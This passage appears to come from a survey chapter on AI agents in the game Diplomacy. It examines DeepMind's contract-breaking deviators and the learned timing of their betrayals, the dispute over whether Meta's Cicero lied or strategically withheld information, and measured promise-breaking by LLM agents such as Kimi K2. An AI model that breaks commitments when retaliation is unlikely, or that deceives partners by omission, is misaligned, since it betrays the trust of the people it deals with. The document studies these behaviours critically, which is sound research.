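Kramár and colleagues kept both networks frozen and added a negotiation stage before each move, in which agents could agree to contracts. A contract is a pair of restrictions, one on each partner's moves in the coming turn. For example, a contract might require Red to move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles and keep its unit in Ruhr out of Burgundy, and require Green to move its unit in Brest to Gascony. An agent that accepts a contract makes a promise about its own next move and receives one about its partner's.

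The agents negotiate under one of two protocols. Under *Mutual Proposal*, the only contract two players can make is peace for one turn. Neither may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre that the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect only if both propose it, and an agent can be at peace with several others at once. An agent simulates the coming turn with and without the contract, and proposes peace if its own average chance of winning is higher with it.

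The *Propose-Choose* protocol allows more detailed deals. Each agent may offer every other agent one contract, which specifies the move of every unit on both sides. Each agent then chooses one contract from all those it has made or received, and a deal exists only if both sides choose the same one. An agent therefore gets at most one deal per turn, and an agent that receives a greedy offer is likely to choose a different contract.

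The agents look for offers that a partner might accept by using the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory. It selects the contract with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. Suppose Red and Green would each have a 10% chance of winning without a deal. A contract that raises Red to 18% and Green to 11% scores 8 × 1 = 8. One that raises both to 14% scores 4 × 4 = 16, so Red offers that one, although the first would give Red a better chance of winning.

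It is hard to estimate what each side would have without the deal, because either could sign with another player. Each agent therefore simulates the whole round of negotiations. It assumes that every pair of players would pick its highest-scoring contract, raises each player's no-deal value to reflect that player's best alternative partner, and repeats the calculation with the new values.

In the first experiments the contracts were binding, because the agents could only choose moves that their contracts allowed. Kramár and colleagues call these agents *Baseline Negotiators*. They played against silent agents in every mix from one negotiator and six silent agents to six negotiators and one silent agent, with 10,000 games for each mix. At best, a negotiator won 2.49 times as often as a silent agent under Propose-Choose and 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with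 the number of other negotiators in the game. Both kinds of agent used the same networks and chose moves in the same way, so the difference came from the negotiators' ability to make deals.

### What an agent gains by breaking its word

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. These *deviators* calculate and make offers exactly as the Baseline Negotiators do, and differ only in how they choose a move after reaching a deal.

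A *Simple Deviator* agrees to a contract, then picks its move as though it had made no deal, and it doesn't expect its partner to keep the deal either. Its move may happen to be one the contract allows. Even this agent won significantly more games than the Baseline Negotiators, probably because its partners still restricted their own moves for its benefit while it gave up nothing.

A *Conditional Deviator* exploits its partner by assuming that the partner will keep the contract and checking whether breaking it would pay off. It compares the best of all its candidate moves with the best move its contracts allow. If breaking the contract raises its chance of winning, even from 20% to 21%, it does so. Otherwise, it keeps the contract. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators.

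An advantage this large depends on the Baseline Negotiators never learning from being cheated. They keep signing contracts with an agent that broke the last one. Their behavior is fixed, like that of the trusting partner in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example.

The Conditional Deviator also looks only one turn ahead and relies on the value network for everything after that. This network learned from games without communication, so its estimates leave out any future deals the agent may lose by cheating. This omission does no harm against Baseline Negotiators, because they never refuse a deal because of an earlier breach.

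Broken contracts of this kind are not clearly lies. When a Conditional Deviator agrees to a contract, it has run the same simulation as an honest agent, in which both sides comply. It considers breaking the contract only afterwards, when it chooses its move. Its program already contains the rule that will lead to the breach, but the agent has no plan to cheat a particular partner when it agrees. Kramár and colleagues describe their subject as honesty and truthful communication, but they measure whether agents keep their contracts.

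### Punishing the breach

The *defensive agents* behave like Baseline Negotiators until another player breaks a contract with them, and then treat that player differently for the rest of the game. This puts them at no disadvantage among honest players, who never give them a reason to react.

One type of agent, the *Binary Negotiator*, stops making deals with any agent that breaks an agreement with it, much like the trigger strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The offender loses the benefit of future deals with that partner but suffers no further harm.

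The other type, the *Sanctioning Agent*, tries to make the offender lose. It normally picks the move that maximises its own chance of winning, *Vᵢ*. After player *j* has broken a contract with it, it maximises

*Vᵢ* − α*Vⱼ*

instead, where *Vⱼ* is the offender's chance of winning and α sets how much the agent cares about hurting it. With α = 0 it wouldn't punish at all, and with a very large α it would ignore its own prospects. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1.

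For example, suppose one move would leave the Sanctioning Agent with a 20% chance of winning and the offender with 25%, while another would leave them with 17% and 15%. The first move scores 20 − 25 = −5 and the second scores 17 − 15 = 2. The agent plays the second, lowering its own chance by three percentage points to lower the offender's by ten. If several players have broken agreements with the agent, it subtracts each of their chances.

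Binary Negotiators and Sanctioning Agents both greatly reduced the advantage of Conditional Deviators. Binary Negotiators beat the deviators or narrowed the gap, although deviators could still do better when few Binary Negotiators were playing. Sanctioning Agents were more effective, and when they outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. The number of these agents matters because a Conditional Deviator breaks a contract whenever it sees even a slight gain, so it can turn most of the other players against it early in the game.

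### An agent that picks its moment

Because a cleverer cheat would wait before breaking an agreement, Kramár and colleagues built a third deviator, the *Learned Deviator*. It keeps every contract until a suitable moment, then behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game. It calculates two quantities each turn to decide when to switch.

One is the immediate gain from cheating, that is, the difference between its chance of winning with its best move overall and with the best move its contracts allow. The other measures how much it has to fear from retaliation. The agent finds the strongest player with whom it currently has a contract and takes the smaller of two numbers: that partner's chance of winning, and the combined chance of all the remaining players. Suppose the agent itself stands at 50%:

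| Strongest partner | All other players | Measure of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 47% | 3% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 45% | 5% | 5% |

In the first row, the partner is too weak to do much damage. In the last row, the game is almost a two-player contest, so the partner already has strong reason to attack the agent and a breach adds little danger. A breach is riskiest in the middle row, where a strong partner that might have fought someone else could turn on the agent instead.

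The Learned Deviator begins to cheat on the first turn when the gain is above one threshold and the measure of retaliation is below another. Only these two thresholds were learned, through a grid search. Kramár and colleagues tried many pairs of values to find the one with the best ratio of wins, running over 40,000 games per pair, each between one deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. The networks, the way the agent negotiated, and the rule by which it chose moves once it had begun to cheat all stayed fixed.

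| Best version of the Learned Deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wins, relative to a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it broke a contract | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The best policy against six Sanctioning Agents was thus to keep almost every contract. It won only 1.7% more often than an average player, who wins about 14% of seven-player games, so its advantage was about a quarter of a percentage point. This advantage may not be real, because chance alone could move the ratio by nearly 3% in either direction over 40,000 independent games, and a search that picks the best of many pairs also tends to pick lucky ones.

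The share of contracts kept may make the agent seem more reliable than it is. An agent that signs one contract per turn, keeps 99 of them and breaks the hundredth to win the game has honoured 99% of its promises, but a partner would hardly call it trustworthy. The win rate of about 53% in games with a breach may also mislead. The agent waits until a breach would gain it a lot and nobody can easily punish it, so it was probably already doing well in those games.

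Human players have long followed a similar policy. Calhamer advises players to break an alliance only when they can overwhelm the victim and prevent retaliation, and adds, "Never stab for one unit." Kramár and colleagues find the resemblance striking and suggest that the game itself may cause it, because it makes betrayal effective when the victim cannot easily respond. But part of the resemblance comes from the agent's design. The researchers chose gain and retaliation as the only factors it could consider, so the search determined only how large the gain should be.

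### Why punishment may wear away

A trigger strategy can deter cheating in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma if players value future payoffs enough, but this is not guaranteed in Diplomacy. The position changes every turn, a breach can leave the victim too weak to respond, and few turns remain for punishment near the end of the game, which is why the Learned Deviator waits so long to break an agreement.

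Kramár and colleagues also examined what might happen if the Sanctioning Agents could learn. They found that the population was only near an equilibrium, so an agent could still gain a little by changing its strategy. It could break a contract late in the game, as the Learned Deviator does, if that agent's small advantage is real, or it could stop punishing others.

The sanctioning example shows why an agent might stop punishing. The Sanctioning Agent lost three points and the offender lost ten. Since the seven players' chances add up to 100%, the other five gained thirteen points between them without doing anything. Each player would therefore prefer that another player do the punishing. A punisher also loses more as more players break their contracts, so agents have the most reason to stop punishing when punishment is most needed.

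Agents might also lose the tendency to punish while everyone is honest. If nobody breaks a contract, agents that would punish a breach play the same way and receive the same reward as agents that would not, so training on outcome rewards does nothing to preserve the tendency. A later change in the network could then remove it without affecting the score, until some agent tried cheating and benefited.

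In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) write that such pressures could gradually erode cooperation. They suggest having the same agents play many games together, or using systems of trust and reputation. In their experiments, no record of broken agreements carried over between games. If one had, an agent that broke an agreement late in one game would have been worse off in the next.

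Calhamer instead recommends choosing agreements that offer little reward for breaking them. For example, Germany and Russia might agree to keep out of the provinces between them that contain no supply centre. A player who breaks this pact captures no supply centre on the first move, so the victim has time to respond. The peace contracts in DeepMind's experiments covered supply centres, so an agent could sometimes break a contract and take a centre in the same turn.

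### Designed breaches and learned ones

The researchers trained the networks behind these agents with reinforcement learning, but only on a version of Diplomacy without communication. They wrote the rules for negotiating, breaking agreements and punishing those who broke them by hand. The study therefore measures how well different strategies do, but doesn't test whether agents would learn them in training. By contrast, agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method described later, learned to retaliate while dividing goods.

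The payoffs still suggest that training could produce either a habitual cheat or a nearly reliable partner, depending on who else is in the training games. If the agent is rewarded for the game's outcome and its partners always trust it, breaking agreements will be reinforced far more than keeping them, because it wins two or three times as often. If its partners punish broken agreements, the same reward would favour keeping almost every agreement, but the agent would still have a reason to cheat whenever it could escape punishment.

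The low rate of broken contracts is also the best result within a narrow range of strategies. The Learned Deviator could choose when to start cheating, but it had to negotiate like an honest agent throughout. It could not, for instance, propose a contract to lure a partner's armies away from a centre it meant to seize next turn. An agent that learned negotiation and movement together might find such breaches and gain more from them. Kramár and colleagues name the separate design of negotiation and movement as a limitation.

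Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) did let agents learn both parts, though in a different game. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* simulates four identical countries from 2016 to 2085. Each country bears the cost of its own emissions cuts, but all four share the benefit. Each year the countries offer one another deals, accept or reject them, and then choose how much to cut. In a deal, a country promises an effort of 0, 0.5 or 1 on methane and requests an effort in return. Each country has its own neural network, trained with reinforcement learning to maximise that country's reward over the whole period. As in DeepMind's study, the agents use no language.

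The researchers varied a fixed penalty for doing less than promised. The table gives ranges over three training runs. The collective reward excludes the penalties, and less negative values are better. If all four countries had made the same fixed effort every year, the collective reward would have been −87.12.

| Penalty | Promises broken | Highest average effort that any country promised | Collective reward |
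|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −89.50 to −88.15 |
| Low | 5–15 of 69 | 0.68 | −85.86 to −85.10 |
| Medium | None | 0.83 | −85.57 to −85.25 |
| High | None | 0.32 | −88.53 to −85.71 |

Without a penalty, the deals did little to stop countries from leaving emissions cuts to others. Training weighted future rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones (the discount factor was 0.999), and every country could see what the others had promised and how much they emitted. The agents could therefore have punished one another over the 70 years, but they did not learn to do so well enough to sustain cooperation. Three runs of one simple model are modest evidence, but they suggest that agents may not develop effective sanctions on their own, even when sanctions would help them all.

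The environment imposed the penalty in this game, so no country had to sacrifice anything to punish another. This removes the temptation to leave punishment to others, which is a risk with DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents, but an agent can still avoid the penalty by promising nothing, as in the earlier calculation. Under the high penalty, the countries kept their word by promising little, and in at least one run a country accepted no deals at all. The deviators in Diplomacy could not choose to promise less, because the researchers had fixed how they negotiated.

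## Cicero, an agent trained to say what it planned to do

DeepMind's agents could only exchange formal contracts, whereas human Diplomacy players negotiate in ordinary language. In 2022 Meta entered an agent called Cicero in an online league, where it negotiated in English with people who did not know which player was a machine. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues designed Cicero so that each message would match the moves it was planning at that moment, and *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) calls it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Cicero still broke promises, and critics accused it of lying.

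Cicero's language model was tiny by current standards, and a separate program chose its moves, whereas many later agents use one large model to write messages and choose moves. Its rates of broken promises are therefore weak evidence about current agents. But because its plans, words and moves came from separate parts, it is unusually easy to trace how a move came to differ from a promise.

### Messages written from a plan

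Bakhtin and colleagues took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and trained it on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 games people played on the website webDiplomacy. A model trained only in this way writes like a Diplomacy player, but its messages need not match what the agent will do. The researchers therefore attached to every message an *intent*, a set of moves for the sender and the recipient. The model learned to write messages that fit the conversation, the board and the intent. For example, if the intent was for the agent to move into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

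The records of human games contained messages and final moves, but no intents. A player's final moves are a poor substitute for intents, because the player may have lied or changed plans after writing. The researchers trained a second model to predict moves from a conversation, and labelled each message with the moves this model predicted if the conversation ended there.

The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes how Cicero's developers tried to keep the second model from learning from liars. They gave each turn a "lie score", the estimated probability that the player would next receive a message such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. They also added the line "I've entered those orders" from each side to the end of every conversation they labelled, so that the model would treat the matter as agreed. In a test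 on 194 messages, 97% of the time the labels included the moves that the message mentioned, compared with 77% for a basic version.

The dialogue model itself still trained on messages from liars, but with labels based on what the messages said the players would do. If a player had promised support and then attacked, the label would ideally be "support", so the model learned to promise support when the plan was to give it. However, because the lie score depends on how likely a complaint is, lies that people seldom notice may have stayed in the data.

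### Planning that stays close to human play

When Cicero plays, a planning program supplies the intents. To choose good moves, the program first has to predict what six other people will do. Self-play alone is a poor way to learn to predict them. An earlier agent trained that way was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy without talk, but it played badly in games with several people because it had not learned their conventions.

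The planner therefore assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do. It looks for the policy *πᵢ*, here a set of probabilities over player *i*'s possible moves, that maximises

*uᵢ*(*π*) − *λ* · D(*πᵢ* ‖ *τᵢ*).

Here *uᵢ* is the player's expected score, and *τᵢ* is a neural network's estimate of how people would play given the board and the conversation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and *λ* sets how strongly human habit counts. If one move is worth *λ* more than another, the odds of choosing it over the other are *e* (about 2.7) times what they would be under *τᵢ*.

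Cicero uses the same method to estimate whether another player will keep a promise. Suppose England has promised to support Cicero, and people in this position keep such promises 90% of the time. Breaking the promise would raise England's expected score by five percentage points. The planner estimates the chance of a breach at about 15% with *λ* = 0.1 and about 94% with *λ* = 0.01. It tries a range of values because England may be more or less calculating.

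The expected scores come from another network, which learned by self-play without any messages because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. So no part of Cicero's training rewarded a message for helping it win. The language model learned to write messages by imitation, and reinforcement learning shaped only the choice of moves. Cicero therefore could not have learned to break promises in the simplest way, from an outcome reward that reinforces making a promise and breaking it together.

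### What happens between a promise and a move

Within a turn, Cicero repeats a short cycle:

1. The planner predicts the other players' moves and picks the best move for Cicero.
2. That move becomes Cicero's half of the intent. For the recipient's half, the planner picks the move that would help Cicero most from those the recipient might plausibly make.
3. The dialogue model writes candidate messages from the intent, and filters remove the bad ones.
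4. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, the planner starts again.
5. When the turn ends, Cicero plays the latest plan.

A message thus reflects the plan at the time of writing, while the move reflects the plan at the end. Suppose Cicero, playing France, promises to support England while that really is its plan. Germany then writes with a tempting offer, and the planner recomputes. It now picks the move *a* that maximises

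*u*(*a*) + 0.003 · log *τ*(*a*).

The promise to England affects this choice mainly through *τ*, because people who have promised support usually give it. If *τ* is 60% for the promised move and 3% for an attack on England, the difference is worth 0.003 × log 20, or about 0.009. If attacking raises Cicero's expected score from 20% to 21%, the gain is 0.010, so Cicero attacks. The promise can decide between moves of nearly equal value, but in this example it is worth less than one percentage point of expected score.

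The estimate of *u* also leaves out much of the downside of breaking a promise. The network that produces it does not take the conversation as input, so it gives an attack the same value whether or not the attack breaks a promise. DeepMind's Conditional Deviator had a similar limitation. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of a game.

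In a comment quoted in the essay *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Adam Lerer, one of the developers, wrote that the team had abandoned deliberate deception partly because Cicero was poor at judging how much a lie would hurt later cooperation. Making the messages match the plan meant that Cicero didn't have to make that judgement when it wrote them. But it still had to make the same judgement when it chose a move, and it was still poor at it.

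Cicero's promises about later turns were backed by even less planning. Its planner worked out only the current turn, and to save time, a model that imitated people filled in the rest of the intent. When Cicero promised not to attack next year, it was saying what a person might plausibly say and had not planned next year's moves.

Cicero also had to work quickly, because turns in the league lasted five minutes. The researchers therefore ran the conversation with each player on a separate machine and used one more to update the orders. Cicero restarted a message only if its recipient wrote while Cicero was composing it, so a message to England could be based on a plan that didn't account for Germany's latest reply.

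### What the filters stopped

Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and rejected 53% of the dialogue model's messages in the league. To catch messages that contradicted the plan, another filter estimated how likely the planned move seemed before and after each message, and rejected the message if the move became clearly less likely. In five test games, 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted the plan, and this filter caught 65% of such cases. Cicero could therefore occasionally misstate its current plan through a writing error.

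A third filter guarded against messages that revealed too much about Cicero's plans. If Cicero planned to attack England, a message based on that plan might give the attack away. In sensitive situations, the program predicted how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages and dropped the three that were worst for Cicero's planned move. Noam Brown, another developer, acknowledged in Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* that the bot "will strategically leave out information".

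This filter made Cicero's choice of words partly strategic again. It favoured messages that led the recipient to act in Cicero's interest, whether or not the recipient understood the situation correctly. It also discouraged Cicero from telling an ally that the plan had changed, since a warning would usually help the ally defend itself. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern's general point that "honesty is a system-level property, not a part-level property".

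### Results against people

Cicero played 40 league games between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. Players could not see one another's usernames during a game, so someone Cicero had betrayed could not easily recognise it in the next one.

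Members of the team credited honesty for some of this success. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on Cicero, told Vice in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie. That fits Lerer's account, in which an agent that can't estimate how much a lie will hurt it does better not to lie. Goff's observation doesn't show that an agent with better foresight would also gain from honesty.

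### Did Cicero lie?

Mike Lewis, also on the team, wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" because its messages matched its current plans. He added, "However, sometimes it changes its mind". The team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, also said that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed, but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

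Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reject this after examining transcripts of the league games. They call Cicero "an expert liar" and accuse it of *premeditated deception*, meaning it made a commitment it never intended to keep. They quote Lewis on backstabbing but leave out his remark about changes of mind, although they argue against that explanation.

Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero proposed to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, which England held, and Germany agreed to do it. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to "support the North Sea". After England accepted, Cicero wrote to Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him" (quoted in a summary of the paper by Park and O'Gara, 2023).

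The offer to England was a promise, and Cicero broke it if France's orders that turn did not include the support. Whether it was also a lie depends on the plan behind the message to England. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot have changed its mind, because it plotted with Germany before it approached England. But the planner ran again after every message, so it could have switched to supporting England after the plot and then switched back. The message could also have been a writing error that the filter missed.

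The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* examines the same messages and concedes that each could have matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it. It still calls this reading absurd, because an agent whose intentions change every few seconds hardly has intentions at all, and because England suffers either way. This is a good reason not to call Cicero trustworthy, but it doesn't establish premeditation, which requires that Cicero already planned to betray England when it made the promise. A direct test would compare the message with the intent that produced it, whereas Park and colleagues argue from the sequence of messages.

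The difference also affects how to fix the problem. If Cicero said things that contradicted its current plan, its developers would need a better dialogue model or better filters. If it kept changing its plan, they could raise the weight above 0.003. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.02 would make Cicero keep its promise even if attacking gained it five percentage points. But *τ* covers all human habits, so a higher weight would also make Cicero more likely to copy people's weaker moves.

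Park and colleagues' other examples are of different kinds:

- **A demilitarised zone.** As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of units, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Carrying out such an attack in the area would break the promise. Nothing in the example shows that Cicero was already planning the attack when it made the agreement.
- **A pact with Russia.** As Austria, Cicero agreed not to attack Russia and later did. This is clearly a broken promise, but not clearly a lie. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to betray it. That is weak evidence of its motive, because intents contained moves but no reasons, and the dialogue model had to make up an explanation that sounded right.
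- **An absence from the game.** After a ten-minute breakdown, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The statement was false, but it wasn't a promise. The model had learned from people who chat about their lives, and nothing in Cicero's plans represented whether it had a girlfriend. The developers had tried to block such inventions with a list of about 100 words and phrases.

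Park and colleagues define deception more broadly, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the machine to have beliefs or intentions, so regularly changing plans without telling the other players could qualify. A few selected examples cannot show how regularly Cicero did this. Meta did not contest the examples in a statement to the news agency AFP, which SpaceDaily published in 2024. It called Cicero "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to use the work in its products.

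### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often Cicero and people broke their promises. They ran 24 games, each with two to four paid human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew machines were taking part, and they marked every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie.

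To find promises, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. If England suggests that Germany move its fleet to Sweden and Germany replies "sure", the program records the move as Germany's commitment. It then checks Germany's final orders and counts a broken promise if the move is missing, regardless of what Germany intended.

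| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken promises detected | Sender marked as a lie | Recipient suspected a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | – |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | – | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | – | – |

By this measure people broke promises more often than Cicero did, yet they suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as one another. They may have been suspicious partly because they knew that machines were playing, since by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were Cicero. In a survey, 45% agreed that the human players communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players did.

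The percentages for broken promises are shares of all messages, most of which contain no promise, so they don't measure what share of its promises Cicero kept. Cicero's rate could be lower than people's because it kept its word more often or because fewer of its messages contained a promise.

The detector was also unreliable. Experts checked 4,792 messages, of which the detector had flagged 39. They agreed with 20 of those and found 8 more that it had missed. Some false alarms came from conditional promises. When one player wrote "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged", the detector recorded an unconditional promise to move. It could not detect broken alliances, because it compared messages with single moves. Such a detector can miss promises like Cicero's pact with Russia, so the low rate in these games does not refute Park and colleagues' examples.

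### How often people lie, and who notices

People marked 318 of their 7,395 messages, or 4.3%, as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues adapted the marking from a study of Diplomacy by Peskov and colleagues (2020), who told players that lying means saying something you know is false to deceive the listener. Wongkamjan and colleagues interpreted this more loosely, so their players also marked hedging about alliances and other messages that felt deceptive.

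Human players lied to Cicero more than to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7% of messages were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people, but they divide both counts by all the messages that people sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient, as in the table, gives 5.3% and 2.0%, a smaller relative difference. They suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they thought it would not hold a grudge.

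Recipients spotted only five of the 45 lies that people told one another. They suspected 7.1% of all messages from people, so marking the same share at random would have caught about three lies. A player who relies on partners to detect and punish lies therefore has little protection, at least in fast games. Broken promises are easier to notice because all orders become public.

The players' markings also show that people make sincere promises and then break them. In one game, Germany asked to keep Burgundy clear, and the human player of France replied, "Yes, we can do that." France marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy. Experts who reviewed 1,611 messages from four games judged 16 to be lies, but the senders had marked 13 of those as truthful. Some of these players may have mislabelled a lie, but others seem to have changed their minds, as Cicero's developers said Cicero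 did.

### Winning by moves more than by talk

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so if all players had been equally good, it would have won about 14. For each of the seven powers, it finished with more supply centres on average than people did.

Cicero's messages seem to have contributed much less. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt at persuasion when one player suggested a move that was not in another's original plan, and a success when the other player then made that move. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%.

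The researchers also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent either normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old human games. The best kind of message gained them 0.2 more supply centres than random ones, a difference that could be due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

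These games show that Cicero didn't need meaningful talk to beat copies of itself. They are weaker evidence about games with people, because Bakhtin and colleagues had already found that sending more messages to a Cicero agent has a negligible effect on the result. In the original league, Cicero's final orders supported other players' units more effectively than the orders it had planned before any talk, so conversation with people did help it coordinate.

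The league results are therefore weak evidence about whether keeping promises helps an agent win. Park and colleagues write that repeated deception helped Cicero to an overwhelming victory in the North Sea game, while Goff credits honesty for its better results. An agent that wins mostly through good moves could have won with either honesty or deception. A direct test would change only the weight Cicero gives to its earlier messages and compare its scores in games against people.

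## General language models playing Diplomacy and other alliance games

Meta's Cicero needed training on Diplomacy and a separate planning program to play the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness, a program that connects a language model to the game, so that ordinary chatbot models can negotiate and give orders without special training or a separate planner. The same model writes the promises and chooses the moves. The four models the researchers tracked broke between a third and a half of their promises, but it is hard to tell how many of these breaches were deliberate.

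### Counting broken promises

The harness describes the board in text, including the provinces and enemy units near each of the model's units. The models exchange messages for three rounds. Each model then writes a private summary of its plans, including whether it intends to fulfil its agreements, and then writes its orders. The instructions include a warning that the model will not see the full conversation when it writes those orders. A model could therefore break a promise simply because its summary left the promise out.

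The researchers tracked Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Alibaba's Qwen3, and Mistral Small from the French company Mistral. Each played France in eight games, and two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as judges:

1. The first judge looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defence (not attacking, or protecting someone), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), joint attack, and support for another player's units.
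2. If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about.
3. The second judge compared the promise with France's orders that turn. Failing to act counted as breaking it.

The table shows the share of promises each model broke. The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral Small are calculated from the rates for each type of promise and the mix of promises each model made.

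| | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| **Qwen3** | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| **Mistral Small** | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| **Kimi K2** | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

These are shares of promises, so they are not comparable with Cicero's 0.8%, which was a share of all its messages to people.

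### Costly promises or failed orders?

In the AAAI conference version of the paper, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) interpret this pattern as "an emergent understanding of strategic cost". In their view, models keep promises that limit them little, such as neutrality, and break those that would limit them most. This is plausible, because supporting another player's attack uses up a unit's turn, while staying neutral limits a model only if it wanted to attack.

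But a player that didn't understand what it would give up by keeping a promise would produce the same pattern if it mostly left its units where they were. Doing so keeps a promise of neutrality but breaks a promise to attack or give support. Many of the models, especially the smaller ones, ordered their units to hold more than half the time. Mistral Small did so 58.9% of the time before the researchers rewrote its instructions to encourage attack.

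Support orders are also hard to write. The order has to name the supporting unit, the unit it helps and that unit's destination, and it fails if the partner does something else. The harness lists the supports that a model's units can give one another, but the model has to work out how to support another player. Duffy and colleagues found that models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong. Adding an explanation and 12 worked examples did little to help. If an order is still invalid after a retry, the harness makes the unit hold, and the judge may record a broken promise.

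Between 6% and 14% of all orders were invalid. That is too few to explain why models broke 60–78% of their promises of joint attack, since most attacks need only ordinary moves. Invalid orders could explain more of the broken promises of support, because the error rate for orders supporting other players may be much higher than the overall rate. Difficult notation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since models also departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases in the much simpler games of Shi and colleagues.

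Broken promises of neutrality are better evidence that a model chose to break its word. Breaking one normally requires a valid order against someone, so a model that is passive or bad at writing orders should do it less often. Kimi K2 still broke 30% of these promises, and Gemini broke 10%. If Kimi K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them overall, and promises of defence and neutrality account for nearly 90% of the remaining gap between the models. The gap is therefore probably not just due to how well they write orders, although Kimi K2 may also have forgotten more of its promises.

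Duffy and colleagues also found more broken promises to immediate neighbours. This fits their interpretation, because neighbours compete for the same supply centres, but distance alone could explain the pattern. Early in the game no French army can reach Turkey, so France keeps a promise not to attack Turkey whatever its intentions.

The judges add their own errors. The first judge's instructions count phrases such as "Let's…" and "We should…" as promises, as well as conditional offers. If France writes "We should attack Germany" and its partner declines, France breaks no promise by staying at home. In a check on 50 messages, copies of GPT-4o agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

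(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Chance alone would have produced an agreement of 0.68, so the copies got only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Because they were all the same model, they could also agree by making the same mistakes. With only eight games per model, the small gap between Qwen3 and Mistral Small means little.

At least one betrayal was clearly deliberate. Kimi K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war in the autumn of 1906 and offered peace if Italy withdrew two armies. Italy complied, but France invaded in the spring of 1908. Kimi K2 wrote in its private diary that the French army in Tuscany could threaten Italy and that moving it to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings. The entry shows that France meant to attack in 1908, but not that it already planned to when it offered peace. The judges could not have counted this breach because they compared promises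 only with orders from the same turn.

A cleaner experiment would have the model choose whose attack to support and a program write the order. If models still broke most of their promises of support, faulty notation could not be the reason. The private summaries could also help, because the model is prompted to state in them whether it intends to keep its agreements before it writes any orders.

### Private notes in So Long Sucker

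*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, an informal online report from 2026, compares models' private notes with what they told one another, which can help distinguish lies from changes of plan. The report has not been peer reviewed.

John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker. Four players place coloured chips on piles, capture piles and may give chips to one another. A player who runs out of chips is eliminated unless someone gives them one, and the last survivor wins. Players need allies to survive, but every alliance has to end before anyone can win.

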